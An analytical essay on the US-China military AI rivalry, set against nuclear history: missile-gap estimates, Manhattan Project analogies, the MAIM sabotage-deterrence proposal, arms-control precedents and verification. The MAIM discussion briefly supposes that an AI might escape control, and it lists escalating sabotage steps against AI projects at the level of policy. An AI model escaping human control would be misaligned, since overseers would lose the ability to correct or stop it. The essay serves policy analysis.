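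Some evidence suggests that Chinese experts see their own side as behind. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. Members of the Chinese armed forces or their academies wrote 20 of these, and people in the defence industry wrote 16. Most of the experts thought the United States was ahead. Researchers at Tsinghua University wrote that Chinese military AI was "still in its infancy", which Bresnick thinks may be an overstatement.

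Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that some military data existed only on paper. Others worried that China had no recent combat data for training its systems and that exercises were a poor substitute. They also criticised Chinese sensors, communications and testing.

These articles are better evidence of what Chinese specialists worry about than of who is ahead. Bresnick selected the 59 because they discussed obstacles, which makes a gloomy picture more likely. Some of the writers had no access to secret programmes, and censorship may have removed other views. Chinese researchers who want funding, like American ones, also have a reason to describe their country as behind. The newest article appeared more than two years before R1, which is a long time in AI.

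### Measuring a lead in military AI

A missile launcher is large and stays in one place, and each one adds about the same amount to a country's strength. Satellites cannot photograph AI software, and a military can copy it to thousands of machines overnight. The same program may also be valuable to one army and useless to another that lacks the data or training to use it. Analysts therefore rely on indirect measures.

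Benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models, give the most exact numbers. On these tests, the American lead in 2026 was very small, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. A podcast that year from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute discussed two "very impressive" new Chinese models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3. But outsiders can test only the models they can access, and Chinese companies have others they have not released. Armed forces also need years to turn a new model into an advantage in battle, and the ranking may change in that time.

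The United States has a clearer lead in computing power. US companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres, according to Transformer, while Chinese developers are short of the best chips. Large data centres are probably the closest thing in AI to a missile site, since they are hard to hide. But a photograph of one cannot show whether the computers inside are training a targeting system or answering customers' questions.

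Fielded systems would be the best measure of who is ahead, but they are also where public evidence is weakest. Chinese procurement requests show what the military wants to buy, but not whether it works. Hegseth has ordered American forces to build AI into a variety of systems, but the order doesn't show whether they have done so successfully. In 2023 Shanahan thought that both militaries were struggling to get AI beyond individual projects.

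The three countries rank differently when judged by combat experience. Russia and Ukraine both use drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission, according to Arbel and Tokson. Russia therefore ranks well above China, and American forces have their own evidence from Iran. But the result of a battle also depends on ammunition, training and the enemy, so it is hard to say how much AI contributed. Success against Iran would not show how the same systems would perform against Chinese jamming.

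On this evidence, the United States is ahead of China overall, but nobody outside the two governments can say with much confidence by how much. Mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks as you do, could mislead analysts as it did in 1960. Americans pay most attention to frontier models, while China's national strategy stresses using AI across industry. If the Chinese military shares that priority, comparing the best models would miss much of what it is building.

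### Who gains from talk of a race

Some critics think companies now do what the Air Force did in the 1950s, describing a threat while selling the remedy. Transformer gives several examples. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI war". Scale AI had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had launched a Manhattan Project for AGI, and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

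Companies use the same argument against regulation. In 2024 opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Officials have their own reasons to invoke China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, calls it an open secret in Washington that attaching the word China to anything gets it done.

These motives are a good reason to check the claims but do not make them false. The Army and Navy presumably had their own interests in the 1950s, yet their missile estimates were much closer to the truth than the Air Force's.

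Transformer's evidence about China is stronger. Beijing's most comprehensive AI strategy does not mention AGI, and the government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power. This weakens the claim that China is racing the United States to AGI, but it is much less relevant to military AI. In 2017 Xi told his armed forces to speed up their preparations for intelligentized warfare, their term for war in which AI shapes how forces sense, decide and act. According to Bresnick, a Chinese lieutenant general called this a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors.

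### The danger of underestimating a rival

Defenders of race language can reply that complacency has also misled governments. In October 1946 American analysts forecast a Soviet atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they considered mid-1953 the most probable date. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) recounts that they repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. Even their worst case, from 1947, was January 1950. According to the National Security Archive, they gave the 1953 date again in September, three days before President Truman announced the Soviet test.

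The analysts had trusted pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had too little good uranium ore. They also believed that export controls were keeping essential equipment out, and they used the American bomb project as their timetable. Better evidence came from a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, who reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Only a nuclear programme could need so much. The quantity implied that Soviet plants could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but the analysts kept to their ore figures. Assuming today that American chip export controls must keep Chinese AI far behind could be a similar mistake.

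The effects of the error are less clear. It contributed to the 1950 closure of the CIA office responsible, and it may have made later analysts more inclined to assume the worst. In August 1950 a CIA memorandum credited the Soviet Union with 25 bombs that it could use against the United States, although the Soviets had no stockpile of ready weapons.

After the missile gap, American forecasts swung again, from too high to too low. Wohlstetter's *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974) compared 51 forecasts that American defence secretaries made between 1962 and 1971 with the missiles and bombers that the Soviet Union later deployed. Even the top of the forecast range reached the real number only nine times. For ICBMs, the middle of the range was on average a third too low. This disproves the belief, common at the time, that the Pentagon always exaggerated. It does not show that governments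 usually underestimate their rivals, because Wohlstetter chose a decade when the Soviet Union was building rapidly and the embarrassment of the missile gap was still fresh.

Wohlstetter also doubted that overestimates automatically drive up spending, since a threat that looks too large may persuade a government that competing is futile. There is therefore no general rule about whether it is safer to overestimate or underestimate a rival. Shanahan proposed that American agencies keep an up-to-date comparison of the United States, China and Russia, covering funding, technology and how each military reorganises itself to use AI. The analysts would have no evidence as conclusive as the satellite photographs of 1961.

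## How far does the comparison with the atomic bomb hold?

For a literature review, Hatz searched two citation databases, a preprint archive and the web, and selected 43 English-language works that use nuclear history or theory to give advice about governing AI. Some look at the early years of nuclear technology, from the discovery of fission to the first attempts at control. Others deal with strategy and international security, international institutions and agreements, or domestic safety rules like those for nuclear power stations.

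Hatz argues that the comparison can be instructive despite the differences between the two technologies, which critics of the analogy usually point to. Concepts from nuclear strategy, such as deterrence, help people say exactly how the cases differ. Nuclear history also offers examples of failed policies to avoid, and it shows that governments once seriously discussed ideas as radical as international control of atomic energy.

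Hatz's selection rules favour the conclusion that nuclear history is relevant to AI. A work had to engage closely with a nuclear case or theory and make recommendations about AI, and someone who thinks nuclear history irrelevant is unlikely to write one. Hatz also excluded proposals to extend existing law to particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons, so the review covers powerful AI in general better than it covers drones or targeting software. Nuclear history does seem useful for warnings, since a policy that failed under easy conditions will probably fail under harder ones. But it doesn't justify predicting that AI will produce a stable balance because the bomb did, unless the same causes are at work.

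### The two technologies compared

The atomic bomb and advanced AI are most alike in their need for scarce inputs. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and an advanced AI model needs large numbers of specialised chips. The United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of this computing power, according to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024). The comparison is still loose, because chips are not radioactive and so are harder to detect than uranium, and because anyone with enough chips can run a model whose trained parameters have leaked.

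AI has a much wider range of uses than nuclear technology. A country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, so inspectors can look for either activity. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries on this basis. Klyman and Piliero find no such dividing line in AI, because a system that helps scientists design drugs could also help a terrorist make neurotoxins.

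Nuclear tests were also easier to notice. In 1949, paper filters on British and American weather aircraft caught radioactive traces of the first Soviet test, though some senior officials in Washington refused to believe the result until they saw more evidence. According to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, there would be no such signal when a country first deploys superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Experts might take some time to agree that it had arrived.

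Ownership is different too. Governments built and owned the first atomic bombs. By Klyman and Piliero's count, companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023, whereas governments built two.

Finally, the bomb had a decisive threshold, whereas the value of AI rises by degrees. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even an old, crude one changes its standing in the world. For the military AI now in service, this is probably the difference that most weakens the comparison, because an army with a slightly worse targeting program is only slightly worse off. People who defend the comparison therefore tend to have superintelligence in mind, since being the only country to have it might matter as much as being the only one with the bomb in 1945.

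### A new Manhattan Project

In its 2024 report to Congress, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The White House has since linked its Genesis Mission for AI to the Manhattan Project, according to a column by the historian Adam Tooze in Caixin.

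These officials hope the United States will again get a decisive weapon before its enemies do. In the 1940s it did so through one government programme with a single technical goal, at sites that Germany and Japan could not reach.

Private American investment in AI was about 1% of GDP in 2025, compared with about 0.4% for the Manhattan Project in its peak year. But the AI money is spread across competing companies that mostly want to sell products. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) argues that this also changes the politics. He cites a colleague's remark that cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market, whereas abruptly halting AI development might.

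An AI project would be harder to protect from the enemy than the Manhattan Project was. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine the Commission's project as a compound in the American desert, filled with chips that the government has commandeered. Satellites could easily spot it and missiles could reach it. A large share of the best researchers it would need are Chinese nationals. The paper predicts that Beijing would try to stop such a project before it succeeded, because Beijing would otherwise have to accept whatever terms Washington set afterwards.

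In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy and that the US government needs more time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI. A crash programme would presumably leave it less time. She does see a useful parallel between an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company, who can decide alone to release a model that others might use to harm millions of people. But a missile does its damage directly, while a released model becomes dangerous when other people misuse it, possibly long after the decision to release it.

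The wartime project is also a warning that a programme begun as a race can outlast the rival it was meant to beat. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first, but the work went on after Germany surrendered in May 1945. In July, 70 scientists signed a petition organised by the physicist Leo Szilard, asking the government to use the bomb only if Japan had refused to surrender. The United States bombed Hiroshima about three weeks later.

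### How long a lead lasts

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, from the summer of 1945 to the Soviet test of August 1949. Espionage helped shorten it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. But even with the design, the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors, which took most of those four years.

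The American monopoly on the atomic bomb gave Washington less power than one might expect. It did not stop Soviet forces from blockading West Berlin in June 1948, and the Americans responded with an airlift.

According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord concluded from the spying at Los Alamos that it is reckless to leave most work on AI safety until a laboratory is close to building very powerful AI. Some people propose waiting because researchers will then know more about what they are dealing with. But even with equally tight security, Ord argues, the main ideas would leak, rivals would stay close behind, and the leader would have very little time to spend on safety.

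Today a rival can learn from an American model without spies. In distillation, developers send a strong model many questions, collect its answers, and train their own model to produce similar ones. Elbaum (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that rivals can do this to the publicly released models on which Pentagon systems depend, without breaking into the Pentagon. In September 2026, according to The Next Web, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

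The American nuclear monopoly lasted about four years. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States in AI in 2025. They also thought China could very likely steal the trained parameters of an American model if it wanted to. The parameters would be more valuable than the bomb designs Fuchs gave the Soviet Union because they are the finished product, though China would still need chips to run the model.

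The yale scholar's rule for military technology in general is that no advantage lasts long, because others copy it or find something better.

In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Paul Bracken (2026) infers that being able to change direction quickly becomes an important advantage in itself.

A short lead could still matter if progress sped up sharply. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. If they did a year's research in a month, a rival six months behind would be missing six years of research at the earlier pace. Nobody knows whether research can accelerate that much, and the case for treating AI like the bomb depends heavily on whether it can.

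### Mutual assured destruction

Once both superpowers had large arsenals, whether either could attack and survive mattered more than who was ahead. Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), neither can. MAD requires a survivable second strike, in which enough of a country's nuclear forces outlast a surprise attack to devastate the attacker. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), MAD has limited conflict between great powers since the late 1950s because an attacker could not find every submarine and mobile launcher or hit every silo in time.

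*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the attacker's choice into a formula. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys all the enemy's weapons, V the value of winning, D the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I the cost of the attack itself. An attack is just worth making when

πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0

which gives a minimum prize of

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

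Suppose that D is 1,000 and I is 1. The prize must then be worth about 112 if the chance of success is 90%, 1,002 if it is 50%, and 9,010 if it is 10%. Deterrence therefore gets stronger as retaliation becomes more destructive and as more weapons can survive a first strike.

The same work argues that a race to AGI lacks this brake. It assumes that the winner would dominate completely, leaving the loser no second strike. It also finds that the severity of an AI disaster has no effect on the decision to go ahead, presumably because the disaster would hit both countries whichever caused it. The result follows from the assumptions, but it depends mostly on the assumption of complete dominance. If the loser kept its nuclear submarines, it would still have a second strike.

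### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think rivals could deter each other from racing to superintelligence in another way, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is a businessman who urged Trump to win "the AI war" two months before their paper appeared.

Their argument starts with a state that seems close to superintelligence. If it succeeds, it may be able to dominate its rivals. If it loses control of the AI, everyone is in danger. A rival therefore has reason to stop the project in either case, and the paper describes a ladder of increasingly violent ways to do so:

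1. Spies collect information about the project.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the training process, so that the finished model performs badly.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy data centres or power plants.
5. The rival threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Protecting a data centre from such attacks would be difficult. Burying it could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could still reach it during construction. A government that understands this should expect its project to fail and so not attempt it. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this situation already exists. To make it safer, they want governments to explain in advance what would provoke them, put large data centres far from cities, and let rivals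 inspect projects.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) resembles mutual assured destruction (MAD) less than its name suggests. Under MAD, states threaten punishment after an attack, while MAIM calls for sabotage before a rival has attacked anyone. Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work and find that MAIM clearly lacks four of them.

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM | Wildeford and Delaney's verdict |
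|---|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | A nuclear launch | Progress is gradual | Missing |
| Visible threat | Defenders see missiles coming | Projects may be hidden or hard to judge | Missing |
| Known attacker | Usually obvious | Saboteurs can disguise themselves | Missing |
| Retaliation survives | Very likely | Unknown | Uncertain |
| Retaliation works | Very likely | Owners can rebuild or move a project | Uncertain |
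| Weapons stay under control | Warheads cannot launch themselves | An AI might escape control | Uncertain |
| Both sides understand the rules | Yes | Not yet | Missing |

Detection is the most serious problem. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold notes that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm, as DeepSeek's success with R1 showed. Progress might also be too fast to follow, or spread across too many laboratories to watch. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and attack by mistake, or it might overlook a real breakthrough and do nothing. Spying could make matters worse, because an operation that monitors a project can also steal from it.

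Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to react. They add that poor visibility would be dangerous in any race, with or without MAIM. This is true, but a policy of sabotage makes mistakes more dangerous. When American analysts imagined hundreds of Soviet missiles in the late 1950s, the United States wasted money, but it might have started a war if its policy had been to attack a rival who seemed about to pull ahead.

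The dispute over thresholds is more evenly balanced. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that deterrence needs a clearly communicated red line. Wildeford and Delaney worry about "salami slicing", in which a country advances in steps each too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as the line. They also argue that a line need not be exact, since American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive, and no rival has brought down the American power grid. But everybody notices a blackout, while full automation of AI research may arrive as the last of many small steps. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI coding agents already have a crucial role in building AI.

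Hendrycks and Khoja have a better answer on attribution. Wildeford and Delaney say that a victim of sabotage may not know whom to punish. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't need punishment, because a project that malfunctions has stopped no matter who was responsible. Their reply addresses deterrence, but not what the victim does next. A government might blame a foreign power for an ordinary bug, since training runs often go wrong by themselves, or it might blame the wrong power for real sabotage.

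Critics also doubt that governments would carry out the threat of sabotage. An American nuclear policy document of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, and Wildeford and Delaney suggest that Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Researchers at the RAND Corporation object that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow a determined rival and force it to spend heavily on protection. They want MAIM to hold for some years, until governments can agree on something more stable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also expect such a regime to be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms would keep changing what a saboteur had to attack.

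The American nuclear monopoly is a closer precedent for MAIM than the later balance of terror. From 1945 to 1949 Washington had a strong reason to stop the Soviet bomb project but never attacked it, probably in part because its analysts did not expect a Soviet bomb until about 1953. Hendrycks and Khoja prefer the example of Iran, whose nuclear programme the United States has tried to stop by force. Unlike China, however, Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

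Two RAND proposals are based on a different lesson from the Cold War. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the United States resilient enough to withstand a rival's lead in AI, much as nuclear forces that could survive a first strike made such a strike pointless. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Both proposals work only if a country can come second without being at the winner's mercy, which in practice means keeping its nuclear deterrent.

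### Could AI make nuclear forces vulnerable?

Submarines and mobile missiles survive because an enemy cannot find them. Bracken thinks AI is changing this by combining data from satellites, drones, hacked phones and other sources. He compares it to the apps American insurers use to track their customers' driving. From location and speed, an insurer can learn a person's habits and tell whether a parent or a teenager is at the wheel. A military might learn the habits of a missile crew in a similar way. The Modern War Institute article adds that advanced AI might detect a submarine from its wake or tiny changes in water temperature.

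AI might also help an attacker build more weapons. The Foundation for American Innovation expects that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. A country with a lead in AI could then afford the weapons for a disarming strike before its rival could build countermeasures. Nuclear forces change slowly. Construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is due to serve until late in the century, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025).

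The case against begins with how close to perfect an attacker would have to be. Suppose a country has 100 launchers, and its enemy has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the enemy destroys all 100 only 37% of the time. In the earlier formula, the prize would have to be worth about 1,735, more than the damage from retaliation. At 99.9% per launcher, the chance of destroying all 100 rises to 90%, and the necessary prize falls to about 106. No attacker could test in advance for such a small but important difference in reliability. However, the chances may not be independent, because a breakthrough that exposed one submarine might expose them all.

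AI can also help the defender. Russian and Ukrainian forces already use decoys that imitate the appearance, radar signal and heat of real equipment. The Modern War Institute article suggests that underwater drones could imitate missile submarines in the same way, and that AI could feed false images to an enemy's satellites. According to the article, the old contest between hiding and finding will speed up, and neither side will keep an advantage for long. The political scientist James Fearon goes further in a paper for Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), arguing that countermeasures could defeat attempts to neutralise a nuclear deterrent even if the attacker had superintelligence.

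Fearon's argument seems stronger for the next several years. A defender can retaliate with only a few surviving missiles, so an attacker would need to be nearly certain of destroying almost all of them. But Rendall and his co-authors warn that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make leaders quicker to use their weapons in a crisis. That fear should be greatest in Beijing, because China has far fewer warheads than the United States. China could respond by building more missiles and hiding them better, and competition in AI would then add to the nuclear arms race.

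## Could arms control work for military AI as it did for nuclear weapons?

People who want a treaty on military AI usually start from the precedent of the United States and the Soviet Union agreeing to limit their nuclear weapons. But the first limits on their missiles came 26 years after the first American offer of nuclear control, which failed. An earlier treaty on battleships had worked for a time without inspectors. The three cases differ in who was ahead and in how much each side could see of the other's weapons.

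### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, from mining uranium to making bomb material, and would inspect the rest. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the system was working.

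The order of these steps was the main obstacle. Under the American plan, Moscow would have had to admit foreign surveyors and give up its own bomb project early, while the Americans kept their bombs during the transition and their know-how permanently. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying all bombs first and setting up controls afterwards. Washington would have given up its advantage in return for a promise. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never adopted.

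A fairer timetable might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb ten months before Baruch presented the plan, and it is hard to imagine him letting inspectors travel freely around the country. Still, a country that is behind in an arms race has an obvious reason to refuse a freeze.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

The naval race before 1914 ended in war, but the victors of that war stopped the next naval race by agreement. In February 1922 the United States and Britain each accepted a limit of 525,000 tons of battleships, Japan 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. The five countries also scrapped dozens of ships, finished and unfinished, and agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years.

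The treaty did not provide for inspections, and they were hardly necessary. Battleships took years to build in shipyards that foreign naval attachés could watch, and navies already kept lists of each other's fleets.

Japan accepted a limit of three-fifths of the American tonnage partly because it could not afford to match American shipbuilding. In return, the treaty barred new American and British fortifications in much of the western Pacific, where Japan's smaller fleet would fight. An unequal limit can therefore succeed if the weaker side expects to do even worse without it.

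The competition soon moved to cruisers, because the treaty limited their size but not their number. Size was also harder to check from a distance, and Italy and Japan built cruisers over the 10,000-ton limit. A second treaty in 1930 limited the number of cruisers too. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, and the Washington limits lapsed two years later.

### SALT and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

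The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969, when both superpowers could already devastate each other after absorbing a first strike. According to Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, American policy first aimed to preserve a lead in nuclear weapons, then turned to deterrence as the lead shrank. In their account, both sides kept seeking an advantage through larger weapons, more warheads on each missile and better defences, and the resulting instability made limits attractive.

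The first SALT agreements, signed in May 1972, limited both missile defenses and missile launchers. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side only two small defensive sites, too few to shield it from retaliation. An interim agreement froze land-based missile launchers at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. The United States could accept the smaller number because it had more bombers and was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile.

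Each side used satellites to check the other's compliance, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them. Satellite photographs could show a silo but not how many warheads its missile carried. The agreement therefore limited launchers but not warheads, and both countries added thousands of warheads in the following years.

Inspectors dealt with a similar problem under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. It banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz recount that experts built a detector to tell the two apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Because the SS-20 had three warheads and the SS-25 had one, inspectors could identify a missile without opening it.

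The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has lasted even though it preserved an advantage for countries that already had nuclear weapons, as the Baruch Plan would have. It let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and required all other members to do without. In exchange, those members got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. The treaty has lasted because Washington and Moscow both wanted it, most other members had no bomb project to give up, and many had a nuclear-armed ally. India, Israel and Pakistan, which did want the bomb, never signed.

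### Whether these conditions exist today

| Condition | Battleships, 1922 | Missiles, 1972 | Military AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals can live with the balance | Yes, Japan got other benefits | Yes, rough parity | Doubtful, China wants to catch up |
| Competing further looks worse than stopping | Yes, because of the cost | Yes, because of instability | Disputed |
| There is something to count | Ships | Launchers | Drones and chips, but not software |
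| Outsiders can check | From the shore | From space | In part |
| Governments control the object | Yes | Yes | Often not, since firms build the models |

The first condition is the most contentious. American officials and companies openly say they want to stay ahead of China. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, quotes the AI company Anthropic as urging the United States in May "to lock in a 12-24 month lead". Beijing would see a treaty that froze AI capabilities now much as Moscow saw Baruch's plan.

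The historian Ferguson draws the opposite conclusion and argues for an early détente based on AI arms control. He thinks the Soviets would not discuss limits until they had caught up, whereas China needs to talk now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable to an American attack. But the Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable in 1946, and it responded by building a bomb as fast as it could.

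The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 is a better precedent for Ferguson, because the Soviet Union signed it while still far behind in long-range missiles. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from far away. It left out underground tests because the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered at most three, so the Soviets could keep catching up by testing underground. A weaker power may therefore accept limits on how it uses a technology long before it accepts limits on improving it.

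Negotiations may also be too slow for AI. The first SALT talks took two and a half years, and missiles changed little in that time. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, warn that the AI systems covered by an agreement might already be out of date when negotiators finish it. This is a serious objection to limits on particular models, but a weaker one to rules about who may order an attack.

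### What an inspector could see

Suppose a treaty required a person to approve every target, and an inspector visited a drone factory. She could count the drones, measure their range and explosive charge, and identify their cameras, radios and processors. She would have grounds to suspect a drone with a camera and a powerful processor but no radio or cable link, because nobody could approve its targets after launch. But most drones have a link, and the same hardware can wait for an operator's order or choose a target by itself. The difference may be a single setting, which the owner could change after she left. Small drones pose a further problem because many workshops can assemble them from commercial parts.

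An inspector in a data centre could compare the number of chips with sales records, but this would not show what the chips were calculating. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a partial solution, in which chips would regularly save snapshots of the model they were training. Inspectors could later repeat parts of the training and check whether the results matched the developer's account.

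Even a perfect version of this system would catch only large projects. Suppose that training a frontier model takes 10²⁶ operations and that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. Finishing the training in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw about 40 megawatts, which is difficult to hide. Suppose instead that a small program for recognising vehicles from a drone takes 10²⁰ operations to train. One chip in any office could do that in less than three days. Monitoring data centres is therefore much more promising for a treaty on superintelligence than for one on the military AI now in use.

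A software update is the hardest of the three to judge. An inspector could confirm that a file was the approved version by computing its cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. The owner could register the hash without handing over the program. But the inspector could not tell from the hash what the program would do, and every update would need a new approval. Armies at war often change their drone software to cope with new jamming or decoys, and they would not wait for a foreign inspector.

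Reading the file would not settle the matter either, because a modern AI model's behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers, and people cannot read a rule about targets in them as they can in ordinary code. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors relied on physical measurements that any trained expert could repeat. Research on the inner workings of AI models has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept. Testing the program would help, but the program might behave differently in untested conditions. Extended testing could also teach a rival how to fool the targeting program.

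### Sharing safety technology

Governments can also make a rival's weapons less dangerous without limiting them. The United States has sometimes helped other nuclear powers prevent accidental or unauthorised explosions. Engineers guard against these with devices such as locks that keep a warhead from working without the right code. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding used interviews and archives to compare four cases and study why the United States helped in some and refused in others.

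| Country | Years | Technology | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic | Shared |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared |

The usual explanations for whether a country shares nuclear safety technology with a rival concern its motives, such as the political cost of helping an enemy or the fear of spreading nuclear weapons. Ding argues that the technology itself also matters. Scientists can explain a simple safety measure without revealing much, but a complex one depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by working together and cannot easily write down. To pass it on without revealing secrets about the weapon, scientists on both sides need to trust each other. They build that trust through sustained technical cooperation, such as the Warhead Safety and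 Security Exchange between American and Russian scientists.

The Soviet case is the most encouraging because the sharing took place in the years of the Berlin and Cuban crises. There is less evidence on complex technology, where Russia is the only success, and its relations with Washington were unusually good for much of that period. The Chinese case ended in 1999, amid American accusations that China had stolen warhead designs. Political motives may therefore explain more of the difference than trust among scientists, but four cases are too few to separate their effects.

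If Ding is right, some AI safety measures would be easy to share and others very hard. American officials could describe in a speech how they keep a person in charge of a launch order. Teaching Chinese engineers to find dangerous faults in a targeting program would require long technical exchanges, and probably sharing test data that would reveal what American sensors can detect. The two countries have little experience of such cooperation on military AI.

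### Diplomacy up to December 2026

The clearest and narrowest agreement so far came on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They set up no way to verify this, and Russia took no part.

Donald Trump and Xi have since gone somewhat further. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

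In describing this agreement, Bessent first spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions" by AI, which would rule out a drone that picks its own target. Moments later he spoke of "major military actions", which would allow such a drone and probably most other military AI now in use. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the agreement would work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

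Competition over chips continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent saw no conflict between the two policies, but Chinese officials may find it harder to separate a policy of mutual restraint from one that holds back only China.

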